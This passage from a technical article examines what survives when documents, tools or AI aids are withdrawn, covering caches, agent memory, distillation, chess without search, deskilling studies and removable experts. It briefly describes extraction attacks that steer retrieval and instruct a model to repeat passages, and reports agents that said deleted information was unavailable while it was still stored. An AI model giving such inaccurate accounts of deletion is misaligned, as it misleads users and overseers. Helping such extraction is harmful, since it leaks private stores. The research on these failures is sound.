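| Accuracy on ten classification tasks | 57.0% | 71.1% | 70.8% |

The store closed 91% of the gap in perplexity, but it made writing much slower. Pasting passages into the prompt, as the insurer's software does, closed only 27%. These were small models from 2023, however, and current ones make far better use of passages in the prompt.

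The researchers tested the effect of a withdrawal by measuring how well SILO predicted each of the seven Harry Potter novels. Average perplexity was 12.9 when the store held the other six, 16.5 when it held none of them, and 17.4 with no store. The share of the novels' contribution retained after deletion should be measured against a store that never held them, which makes it 0. Using 17.4 as the baseline gives 0.2 because it includes the gain from other authors' books.

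The guarantee covers only the store, so SILO's weights could still contain something about Harry Potter from, for example, the Hacker News discussions in its training data. Later designs try to keep facts out of the weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a model trained to look facts up in a database. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, deleting database entries made the model forget the chosen authors without harming its other abilities. With a newer version, *Co-LMLM* (2026), TOFU's statistical test could not distinguish the model after deletion from one that had never learned about those authors.

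In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) checked 12,228 deletions from the 2025 model's database and twelve databases they built. They asked each question with the fact in the database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and the search switched off. With the search off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time, so its weights held almost none of these facts.

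With search on, deletion cut accuracy from about 46% to 1% on the model's own database, but only from 33% to 14% on databases that contained other routes to the same answer. For example, if someone deletes the entry for the capital of the United States, an entry for its seat of government still leads to Washington. Accuracy without search was close to zero, so about 40% of the accuracy that search had added on those databases remained after deletion.

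Whether that is a failure depends on why the document had to be deleted. The publisher of the knee guide has no claim on a recovery time that a rival's guide also gives. But a patient who wants the insurer to forget a diagnosis will care if three other letters imply it.

### Copies outside the store

Ordinary use of a retrieval system spreads a document's content to other places, and deleting the original leaves these copies intact.

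| Copy | How it fills | What clearing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | The system copies the whole store on a schedule | Deleting old backups, or repeating the deletion after every restore |
| Saved answers | Staff paste answers into letters and claim files | Searching those files for material from the document |
| Answer cache | The software keeps answers and reuses them for similar questions | Deleting each answer that drew on the document, or emptying the cache |
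| Stored model states | The provider saves the model's calculations on a text to avoid repeating them | Discarding every calculation from the document onwards |
| Conversation logs | The software records prompts, including the passages it fetched | Deleting or editing each affected record |
| Agent memory | An agent writes notes and summaries for later sessions | Deleting the notes and rebuilding the summaries without them |

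An answer cache can keep returning answers based on deleted passages. Suppose another adjuster asks how long a builder should rest after a knee replacement. The question's vector is so close to that of the roofer question that the software returns the saved answer without searching the store. Unless each saved answer lists the passages it was based on, the insurer has to empty the whole cache, which makes answers a little slower and more expensive until it refills. Logs are harder to delete, because an insurer may have to keep records of how it decided a claim.

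Stored model states are easier to overlook because they contain no readable text. As a model reads, each layer calculates a key vector and a value vector for every token, which the model uses to process later tokens. Providers save these vectors in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to read the same text twice. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, loaded such caches in place of the original text and got the same answers to all 700 test questions on two models. Anyone with the same model could therefore use a saved cache of the knee guide in place of the guide itself.

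Clearing one passage from the middle of a cache is also difficult, because the model calculated everything after that passage with it in view. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, prove that an agent which has run for T steps, and first saw the unwanted item at step τ, must in the worst case repeat

T − τ + 1

steps to reach the state it would have had without the item. If the item arrived at step 41 of 50, that means 10 steps instead of the 50 that a full restart would take. The proof assumes that the agent has taken no irreversible action since then, such as sending an email.

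Simpler remedies failed in the researchers' tests. Deleting the item from the agent's memory left leakage unchanged at 86 to 100%, because summaries and plans in the running session still held the content. Telling the agent to forget the item worked on a single question, but a set of six probing questions got the agent to reveal it every time. When the researchers removed the item from the source text, the agent still acted on a withdrawn preference in 80% of cases without mentioning it, so a search of its replies would have found nothing.

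### What agents keep in memory

An agent's long-term memory often lasts beyond a session, and its summaries can outlast the records used to build them. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, let the software build a summary and then deleted the original record. A single direct question recovered the code in about two thirds of cases. Agents that had never seen the code never produced it in 200 attempts on either of two test sets, so guessing can't explain the result. Deleting and rebuilding every summary that drew on the record reduced recovery to zero.

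The summaries in that experiment were word-for-word copies, so the two-thirds figure is a poor guide to agents that condense their notes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, used summaries of key facts, which left out most of the random codes. Attackers could recover a code from the summaries in about 20% of cases, and deleting the original record did not change that rate. Here too, any method that also dealt with the summaries reduced recovery to zero.

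These repairs depend on knowing which notes came from which record. They also don't help when unrelated records imply the deleted fact. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by writing 456 secrets into long conversations and scattering clues to each across ordinary messages. After the message that stated a secret was deleted, a model that saw all the surviving clues could still work it out in 85 to 99% of cases. When a language model chose ten further messages to delete, the figure was still 39 to 76%, even though deleting five well-chosen messages would always have been enough.

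The agents' answers made the deletions look much more thorough than they were. In the design that stores each message separately, the agent's own search found the right answer for only 8 to 11% of the secrets after the extra deletions, but the surviving messages revealed 41 to 46%. A better search tool could recover those secrets. Zhang and colleagues planted the clues in the messages, so their figures don't show how often real conversations contain such clues.

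Users may not be able to tell whether a deletion took place. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested what happens when a user asks an agent to forget something. Only one of the memory systems it tested, LangMem, could remove items during a conversation. The systems with no means of removal kept the item in storage, even when the agent replied that the information was unavailable. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes a deletion that misses the derived copies as only a "retrieval edit". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes finding and removing everything made from the deleted source, then rebuilding the rest from material the user may still keep.

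### Training a model on the store

The copies described so far are in separate files, which the insurer can delete once it finds them. But if the insurer has trained its model on the guides, their content is in the weights, and the model can answer questions about knee surgery without the store.

Training a model directly on the documents may teach it little. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, trained Llama 3 8B on the unaltered text of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. The model then answered questions about the texts slightly worse than before. A model usually learns a fact only after training on it in many different forms, and most facts in a small collection appear only once or twice.

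The researchers therefore had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text, then describe how pairs and triples of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for every token in the originals. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of this text. Rephrasing the originals helped much less.

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy without the texts | Accuracy with retrieval |
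|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Trained on the generated text | 56.2% | 62.6% |

If a company had used retrieval with the original model and trained a copy of that model before losing the texts, its retained share would be (56.2 − 39.5) ÷ (60.4 − 39.5), or 0.80. If it had already been using the trained model with retrieval, its earlier score would have been 62.6% and its retained share would be 0.72.

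The retained share might be lower for a stronger model, which can get more out of the texts. GPT-4 scored 51% from memory and 86% when given the right article, a gain of 35 points compared with Llama's 21. But training methods have improved since 2024. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), which trains on both generated questions and generated documents, reports that this approach can outperform retrieval as it scales, which would put the retained share above 1.

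In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained a small KV cache for each collection without changing the model's weights. The model first writes questions about parts of the text and answers them with that text in view. Training then adjusts the vectors in the cache until the model gives nearly the same token probabilities without the text as it did with it. On tests with long documents, a model using these caches, called Cartridges, scored as well as one with the full text in its prompt and used 38.6 times less memory. When the score after withdrawal equals the score before, the retained share is 1 regardless of the baseline.

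Training one Cartridge for an 8-billion-weight model took about 30 minutes on a machine with eight high-end processors. At that rate, a user with a day's notice could copy nearly 50 collections on a single machine.

A Cartridge is at least a separate file, so the insurer could delete it. But if one Cartridge covered all the guides, removing the knee guide would require retraining it on the rest. Making one for each guide would avoid this, but *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) found that Cartridges trained in isolation fail badly when a model loads them together. The paper's method for training one per document solved that problem and beat a single joint Cartridge by up to 30 points.

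The insurer's surest way to remove knowledge from the weights is to go back to a copy of the model from before the training, which also discards whatever else the model has learned since. Unlearning might be enough, since some methods removed recently learned birthdays almost completely in Deeb and Roger's tests, but knowledge from training on 350 tokens of commentary for every token of a guide would probably be harder to remove. The insurer would also have to delete the generated text, because it could use that text to train another model.

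### Reconstructing a store from outside

People who were never given the documents may also have copies of parts of them. A customer who can query a retrieval system can save its answers, and some queries are designed to extract as much of the store as possible. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six such attacks on stores of medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon articles.

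Most of the attacks combine text that steers the search towards new passages with an instruction to repeat whatever the search finds. Without defences, more than half of the passages that the most effective attack fetched were distinct. The share of the store that an attacker obtains also depends on the store's size and the number of questions. A thousand questions that fetch five passages each can reveal at most 5,000 passages, which might be all of a small firm's documents or a tiny part of a large publisher's.

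A filter that rejects suspicious questions stopped most attacks, but it did not stop an attack that used natural questions and never asked for exact text. That attack mostly obtained paraphrases, which would still be enough for someone who wanted the facts. The strongest defence was to return only passages that closely match the question, but requiring too close a match also kept useful passages from honest users.

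### Auditing one deleted document

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether deleting the knee guide worked. It writes 100 questions that the guide answers and asks its system all of them before the deletion, after deleting the guide and its index entries, and after clearing the other copies. It also tests a system that has the same model and the same other guides but has never been exposed to the knee guide. The figures below are invented for illustration.

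| System | Accuracy | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 90% | 1 |
| After deleting the guide and its index entries | 62% | 0.6 |
| After also clearing caches, saved answers, logs and agent memory | 27% | 0.1 |
| Matched system that never had the guide | 20% | 0 |

The matched system scores 20% because other guides cover some of the same material and the model has some medical knowledge of its own. Without this comparison, the insurer might have attributed the entire final score of 27% to a failed deletion.

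The remaining 7 points could come from the weights or from a copy that the insurer missed. To find out which, the insurer can switch off retrieval and memory in both systems, much as Raeesi and Roed did, and ask the questions again. If its own model still does better than the matched one, the weights are the likely source. But a 7-point difference on only 100 questions could easily be chance, so the insurer would need to repeat the audit on more documents before paying to retrain a model.

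The audit can also create the copies it is meant to find, because every test question adds to the logs and may add an answer to the cache. The insurer should therefore run each test on a fresh copy of the system, as Zhang and colleagues did. Some questions should repeat wording that staff have used before, which is most likely to hit the cache, and others should use new wording to test everything else.

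Someone should also read the replies. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, a scoring program that checked for a particular answer format recorded no recoveries from a Mistral model, although 77 of the model's 104 replies contained the secret.

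## Taking away tools and search

The guide to knee surgery had fixed contents, so a saved copy could replace it. A tool such as a calculator or a chess engine produces a new result for each new input, so saved results are soon of little use. For example, the insurer's claims model might send details of each damaged car to a licensed calculator that estimates the repair cost. If the licence ends, a model trained on a year of those estimates may have learned enough of the pattern to price new repairs itself. The quality of this learned heuristic would depend on what the tool was doing.

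### Playing chess without search

A chess engine chooses a move by searching through sequences of possible moves and replies and judging the positions they lead to. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the outcome of this search from the current position alone (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*).

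They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had an engine called Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, about 24 years of work for a single processor. Their largest network had 270 million weights, far fewer than a typical language model. Given a position s and a possible move a, it assigns probabilities to 128 bands of winning chance between 0 and 100%. Its estimate of the move's value is the average

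Q(s, a) = Σₖ zₖ P(zₖ | s, a)

where zₖ is the winning chance in band k. To play, the network calculates this for every legal move and chooses the highest. It never works out what the opponent might do next.

| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million weights | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
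| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100% |
| Leela Chess Zero, network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, complete | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The tournament ratings come from games among the programs and can't be compared with human ratings. The largest network reached 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. Its rating against bots on the same site was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost positions while bots play on, and that bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

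How much of Stockfish's ability the network kept depends on the measure. A player choosing moves at random would solve almost none of the puzzles, so on puzzles the retained share is about 0.96. In a match, a rating gap of D points gives the weaker player an expected share of the points equal to

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D ÷ 400))

The network's Elo rating is 412 points below its teacher's, so it should score about 9% in games against the teacher, compared with 50% for an equal opponent. A game requires dozens of correct moves, rather than the few needed for a puzzle, and a single mistake can lose the game.

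The network can't have got these results by memorising positions, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. It learned which features make a position good or bad. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows how specific this learning can be in a similar network built for Leela Chess Zero. That network recognises a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break, and finds the only move that draws. It also plays to trap a rook when a pawn blocks the rook's retreat, but not when the pawn is missing.

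The network only approximates Stockfish's calculation. It estimates whether positions like the current one are usually won, whereas Stockfish can check whether a particular sequence of moves wins. The network also does the same amount of computation on every position, so it can't spend longer on a hard one. Stockfish gained 224 rating points when it could vary the time it spent on each move while using roughly the same total time.

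The network has two other weaknesses because its input is only the current position. It can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. And when several moves all look certain to win, it may switch between plans and let the opponent escape defeat. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm that the position was winning and pick the move. The player that faced people and bots on Lichess therefore still relied on Stockfish, its teacher, when it was winning easily. Without Stockfish, some of those wins would probably have become draws.

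A chess player who lost Stockfish would have little use for the copy anyway, because Leela Chess Zero beats the copy even with Leela's search switched off. Leela learned by playing against itself, without Stockfish's evaluations.

### Training slow procedures into direct answers

Language models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which is slower than answering directly. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to keep the benefit of these steps while answering directly. The title uses psychologists' names for deliberate thought (System 2) and automatic thought (System 1).

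They ran a slow procedure on questions without known answers, usually several times, and kept the final answer only if it was consistent. They then fine-tuned the same model, Llama-2-70B-chat, to give the final answer directly, without the intermediate steps. The procedure varied by task. For the coin-flip and last-letter tasks, the model first rephrased the question. When a question contained a misleading hint, the model rewrote it without the hint. To compare two answers, it listed criteria, scored each answer on every criterion and combined the scores.

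| Task | Direct answer, before | Slow procedure | Direct answer, after | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 0.93 |
| Answering despite a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 1.22 |
| Judging answers (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 1.54 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 4.69 |
| School maths problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | −0.01 |

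Where the method worked, the trained model used far fewer tokens than the slow procedure. To judge two answers, it generated only four, compared with about 2,100. Shares above 1 are partly due to the filter, which removed many of the slow procedure's mistakes, and partly due to simple practice. Training the model on its own direct answers to the last-letter task brought it to 69.5%, so the share of 4.69 is weak evidence about the procedure itself.

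In school maths, the model kept none of the gain from written working. Its training set contained 7,461 questions with final answers, about 57% of them correct, but no working. A word problem often needs one result before the next calculation can start, and a model that must answer immediately has to complete all these steps within its fixed number of layers. Judging an answer or ignoring a hint involves fewer dependent steps. This explanation fits the table, although Yu and colleagues leave open which tasks their method suits.

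Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output limits to stop them from reasoning in text. GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019, so a current model answering directly might well be able to carry out a procedure that Llama 2 could not.

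### Models tested without their tools

External tools are harder to absorb than a model's own written steps, because they may have abilities that the model lacks. In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models (which read images as well as text) four specialist tools for finding objects, tracing their outlines, measuring distance and estimating orientation. The researchers trained the models to use the tools, then rewrote the successful sessions as plain descriptions of what the tools had found and how this led to the answer. They then trained the models to produce that reasoning from the image alone. The table gives the results for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights.

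| Test | Original model | Trained, with tools | Trained, without tools | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions combining several spatial skills | 35.3% | 91.3% | 72.7% | 0.67 |
| Reasoning about a scene from a few views | 29.3% | 84.6% | 73.8% | 0.80 |
| Judging which point is nearer | 68.1% | 91.8% | 80.8% | 0.54 |
| Relative positions of two cameras | 25.8% | 53.8% | 32.3% | 0.23 |
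| Planning an object's path | 25.8% | 55.2% | 54.6% | 0.98 |

The same model trained without tools, on final answers alone, may be a fairer baseline. It scored 52.7% on the combined questions, which lowers the retained share from 0.67 to 0.52.

Training a model to use tools doesn't by itself prepare it to lose them. A version trained only on tool use scored 89.0% on the combined questions with tools and 42.2% without, a share of 0.13. The developer therefore has to train for the withdrawal while the tools are still available. Tool training doesn't have to damage a model's unaided ability, though. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a method for training models to run code as they work through maths problems, and reports that the models kept their ability to solve problems without running code.

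Taking away tools usually reduces a stronger model's performance less. The same image tools raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average across all the tests from 62.0% to 68.1%, while the untrained Qwen model gained 21 points. On one test, which involved rearranging objects, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher without the tools (56.4%) than with them (49.5%).

Web search shows a similar pattern, with one exception. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four models 783 questions about facts from before their training ended and another 288 whose answers changed afterwards. The paper's latest version reports tests from August 2026.

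| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, with search | Newer facts, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% |

Losing search would lower the small models' scores on older facts by more than 30 points and the large models' scores by about 15. Kale chose the questions about newer facts so that no model could know the answers from training. Without search, even the best model could give only outdated answers to these questions.

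Training can improve a model's use of facts it already has. *SSRL* (2025) trained models to write search queries and answer them from memory. It reports that these models consistently outperformed ones that used Google or another language model as a search engine. In *MMSearch-R1* (2025), training a model with a search tool increased the number of questions it answered correctly without using the tool. Some of that increase may have come from the model learning not to search for things it already knew. Without search, models trained either way would still miss whatever changed after training.

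### Scripts and skills that stay behind

An agent can also keep the benefit of a tool by using it to write a program before access ends. Suppose the insurer's agent uses a hosted coding model to write a script that reads repair invoices and adds up the costs the policy covers. The script is ordinary code on the insurer's own machine, so it still runs after the provider closes the account. The retained share is 1 on invoices like those the script was written for.

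However, the script can't adapt. If a garage changes its invoice layout, the script may fail or, worse, add up the wrong column, and the insurer no longer has the model that could repair it. Any part of the script that calls the hosted model, perhaps to read handwriting, stops working when the account closes. An insurer that expects to lose the model would benefit from first having it write tests and maintenance instructions for the script.

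Agents also save procedures, often called skills, in plain language. A skill might list which records to check before paying a claim, in what order, and which mistakes to avoid. A model has to carry out the skill, but a different model can often do this. The home-care scheduling company's improved instructions are a small example.

Some developers train knowledge of tools into a model's weights instead of supplying it as text. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning small models on an industrial tool catalogue so that they can plan without reading the tool descriptions. It also describes SKILLO, a method that gives an agent written skills during training and gradually withdraws them until the agent works without them.

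A model's memorised knowledge of tools can be fragile. *ToolSense* (2026) tested models that had learned to pick suitable tools from memory. They scored 90 to 96% on requests worded like their training examples, but at least 50 points lower on more realistic requests. On those, the best model scored 44.4%, while an ordinary search through the tools' written descriptions scored 55.6%. After access is withdrawn, a text file of skills may therefore be more useful than a model that has memorised them, and it is easier to correct.

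### Which tools a model can absorb

A model can learn to do a tool's work only if it receives the information that the tool uses. *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this condition held for tools that perform tasks such as reading text in images and locating objects. A vision model works from a processed version of each image, in which small print may no longer be legible, while the tool can read the original. The researchers therefore reran each tool on the processed version. If the tool still led to the right answer, the model had the necessary information and lacked only the computation.

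The researchers then took the questions that tools had helped the original model answer, and measured the share that a model trained with tools could now answer alone but a model trained without them could not. When the processed images still contained the necessary information, this share peaked at about 19% and later fell to 14%. When they didn't, it stayed near 2%, which is within noise. When the researchers used higher-resolution versions of those images, the model learned the skill almost as well as in the other cases.

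These proportions are low because ordinary training with tools doesn't reward a model for learning to do without them. Cui and colleagues' own method rewards this by blocking more and more of the model's tool calls and making the model predict what the tool would have returned. A hidden copy of the tool provides the correct output for comparison. Without any tools, the resulting model outperformed most of the tool-using models they tested.

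Training can't give a model live data. If the insurer trains a model on a year of repair estimates, the model learns what a new door cost that year. It might guess that prices will rise, but it can't know that a factory closure last week doubled the price of headlights. The retained share falls as prices change, and more training on the old estimates won't raise it.

Exact calculation raises a different problem, since the model has all the information and may know the method perfectly well. If it gets each step right with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability

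pⁿ

assuming that errors are independent and it doesn't catch them. A model that is right 99.99% of the time on single steps would complete a 10,000-step calculation correctly only 37% of the time. Training on worked solutions helps with shorter problems. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, had a model solve maths problems with algebra software, then had other models rewrite each use of the software as written steps and check that the steps gave the same result. Fine-tuning on about 11,600 of these solutions improved a small model's results on competition maths without the software. But the check also excluded any calculation that the models couldn't reproduce in words.

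Taking away a calculator is still a weak measure, because the user can write a replacement. Free programming languages do exact arithmetic at any scale, and a competent programmer or coding model can reproduce most calculation tools from a description of what they do. Users can't replace live data unless another supplier sells it.

Physical action and permission depend on things outside the model. A model may learn to plan a robot's movements, but it can't lift a box once the owner disconnects the robot. The insurer's agent may know every step of paying a claim, but the bank decides whether to accept the payment. If the bank cancels the agent's access and the agent has no other account, its retained share for making payments is zero.

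### People who lose an aid

A person who loses access to an AI tool may be less capable than someone who never had it. Bastani and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a tutor version that gave hints rather than answers, and a control group worked without AI.

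As Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), the students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice, and those with the tutor 127% higher. Then everyone took an exam without AI. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group. If the control group's score counts as 100 on both occasions, their retained share is

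(83 − 100) ÷ (148 − 100) = −0.35

This figure is rough because the practice problems and the exam were different tests. The minus sign matters most because it means the students would have done better in the exam if they had never had the chatbot.

The students who used the tutor did about as well as the control group. They had learned about as much as they would have without AI, and kept roughly none of the advantage shown by their much higher practice scores. Students with the ordinary chatbot probably copied answers instead of practising. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper discussed by FutureEd, adds evidence that students who use AI for maths problems can skip the effort that teaches them the subject.

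These students were still learning the skill, but a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined doctors who already had it. In late 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, and then used it for some examinations but not others. The study, summarised by Zhou in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

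A pooled analysis of 44 trials found that such systems raise detection by 8 points while in use. If this one did the same, a 6-point fall would mean a retained share of −0.75. But the Polish study didn't assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients included more men, but this can't explain the fall, because men have adenomas more often, which should have raised detection. Zhou's more serious objection is that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how many growths they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study, and lists seasonal variation as another possible cause of the fall.

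*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested withdrawal more directly. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI aid, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

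| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors appear to have kept more than half of their gain, but they saw a different mix of patients in the last phase. After adjusting for this, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference between these doctors' results before the AI was introduced and after it was removed. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI and showed no clear loss without it. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate decline. The data for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 percentage points, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

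There is also some evidence that doctors can learn from such an aid. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better on their own than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. Still, an aid that points at a growth shows the trainee what to look for, whereas a chatbot that gives a student the finished solution leaves them little reason to work it out.

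The insurer's risk depends on which of these situations its adjusters are in. Those who sorted claims by hand for years before the model arrived may be slow for a few weeks after they lose access to it. Those who joined later and only approved the model's decisions have no earlier skill to fall back on.

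## Designs that make withdrawal effective

An insurer that might lose its hosted model can prepare by having some of its adjusters keep handling claims without it. Developers can also prepare for withdrawal by building a model from parts that can be removed cleanly, keeping an essential part on their own machines, or running the service so that they can end access quickly.

### Experts that an owner can take back

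Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains several networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) used this structure to let a dataset's owner contribute to a model and later withdraw from it.

A model with 7 billion weights was first trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. A new expert was then trained on each of seven other datasets, including news, code, maths and Reddit posts. Each new expert starts as a copy of the public expert and trains alongside it, while the public expert and the rest of the model stay frozen. Because all the new experts train with the same frozen public expert, they are easier to combine later. A data owner could do this training on its own machines and hand over only the finished expert.

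The router gives each expert a score for each token:

score = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, rᵢ is a matching list for expert i, and bᵢ is a negative adjustment. Without the adjustment, an expert trained alongside only the public one might be chosen for tokens that suit another expert better. The four experts with the highest scores process the token. To withdraw a dataset, the model's operator deletes the expert trained on it, along with rᵢ and bᵢ. No other expert was trained on that data, so nobody has to search the remaining weights for it.

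| Test | Public model alone | With all seven added experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| Maths | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |

If all seven owners withdrew, the scores would fall to those of the public model, which corresponds to a retained share of 0. The router of the version in the table was tuned on public text that resembled the owners' data, which could leave a faint trace of that data behind. Skipping this step lowers the average only to 51.3.

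Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal once, by removing the news expert. News writing got worse and other tasks hardly changed. This was an easy test, because all seven experts together had added less than 5 points to news writing. Withdrawing the maths expert might leave more of the mathematical skill in place, because another owner's expert could supply some of it. A model trained further on the educational texts alone scored 13.6 in maths, compared with 8.2 for the public model.

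A version of FlexOlmo with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per token as an ordinary 7-billion-weight model. In a smaller comparison with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a conventional mixture of experts trained on all the data together with about twice the computing power.

Deleting an expert also removes it only from the operator's copy. Shi and colleagues published the combined model, so anyone who downloaded it has all the experts. An expert can reproduce some of its training data. When the researchers gave the combined model the openings of 10,000 maths documents, it reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the data. They advise owners of private records to use differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can affect the weights.

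### Confining a skill to weights that can be deleted

Removing a group of experts from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model doesn't cleanly remove one capability. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) describes tests on a model that uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. The researchers removed groups of experts that seemed to specialise in maths, code or a particular language, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number at random. Most of the apparent specialisation disappeared in this comparison.

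Single neurons specialize more clearly by subject. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), switching off the 10% of neurons most important for code cut scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models studied. Switching off the same number of unimportant neurons changed the scores by no more than five points. But a low score doesn't show that a skill is hard to relearn. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which models quickly relearned concepts that researchers had pruned from them.

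Cloud and colleagues therefore control where a model stores a skill as it learns. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes. In its simplest form, the developer divides the weights into a group to keep and a group to delete later, and updates them with

θ(keep) ← θ(keep) − η m g(keep)

θ(delete) ← θ(delete) − η g(delete)

where g is the direction that most quickly raises the error and η is the step size. The mask m is 0 for text on the unwanted subject and 1 for other text, so text on the unwanted subject changes only the weights that the developer will delete.

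Gradient routing has an advantage over leaving unwanted text out of training when some of that text is unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of forests and trees. When they had labelled every relevant story, filtering out those stories made the knowledge hardest to restore by retraining. When they had labelled only some, gradient routing did better than filtering, though it did more harm to the model's other abilities. Their explanation is that the labelled stories build up useful features in the deletable weights. The model then uses those features for unlabelled stories too, so the same knowledge is less likely to form elsewhere.

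They also tried the method on a model with 0.7 billion weights, using 20 words and word fragments such as "virus" and "genome" as labels. Deletion at first damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text more than those of virology text, so they had to repair the model with a little more training. After they retrained it on two virology examples, which is a very weak attack, its error was still 0.18 above the original level on virology and only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

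In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. They switched this part off for some of the other articles, so the rest of the model had to learn to work without it. To test whether the capability could be restored after they deleted the reserved part, they retrained the model on biology until it predicted such text as well as a normally trained model did. They did the same with models trained on filtered data and models that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations.

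| Method | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |

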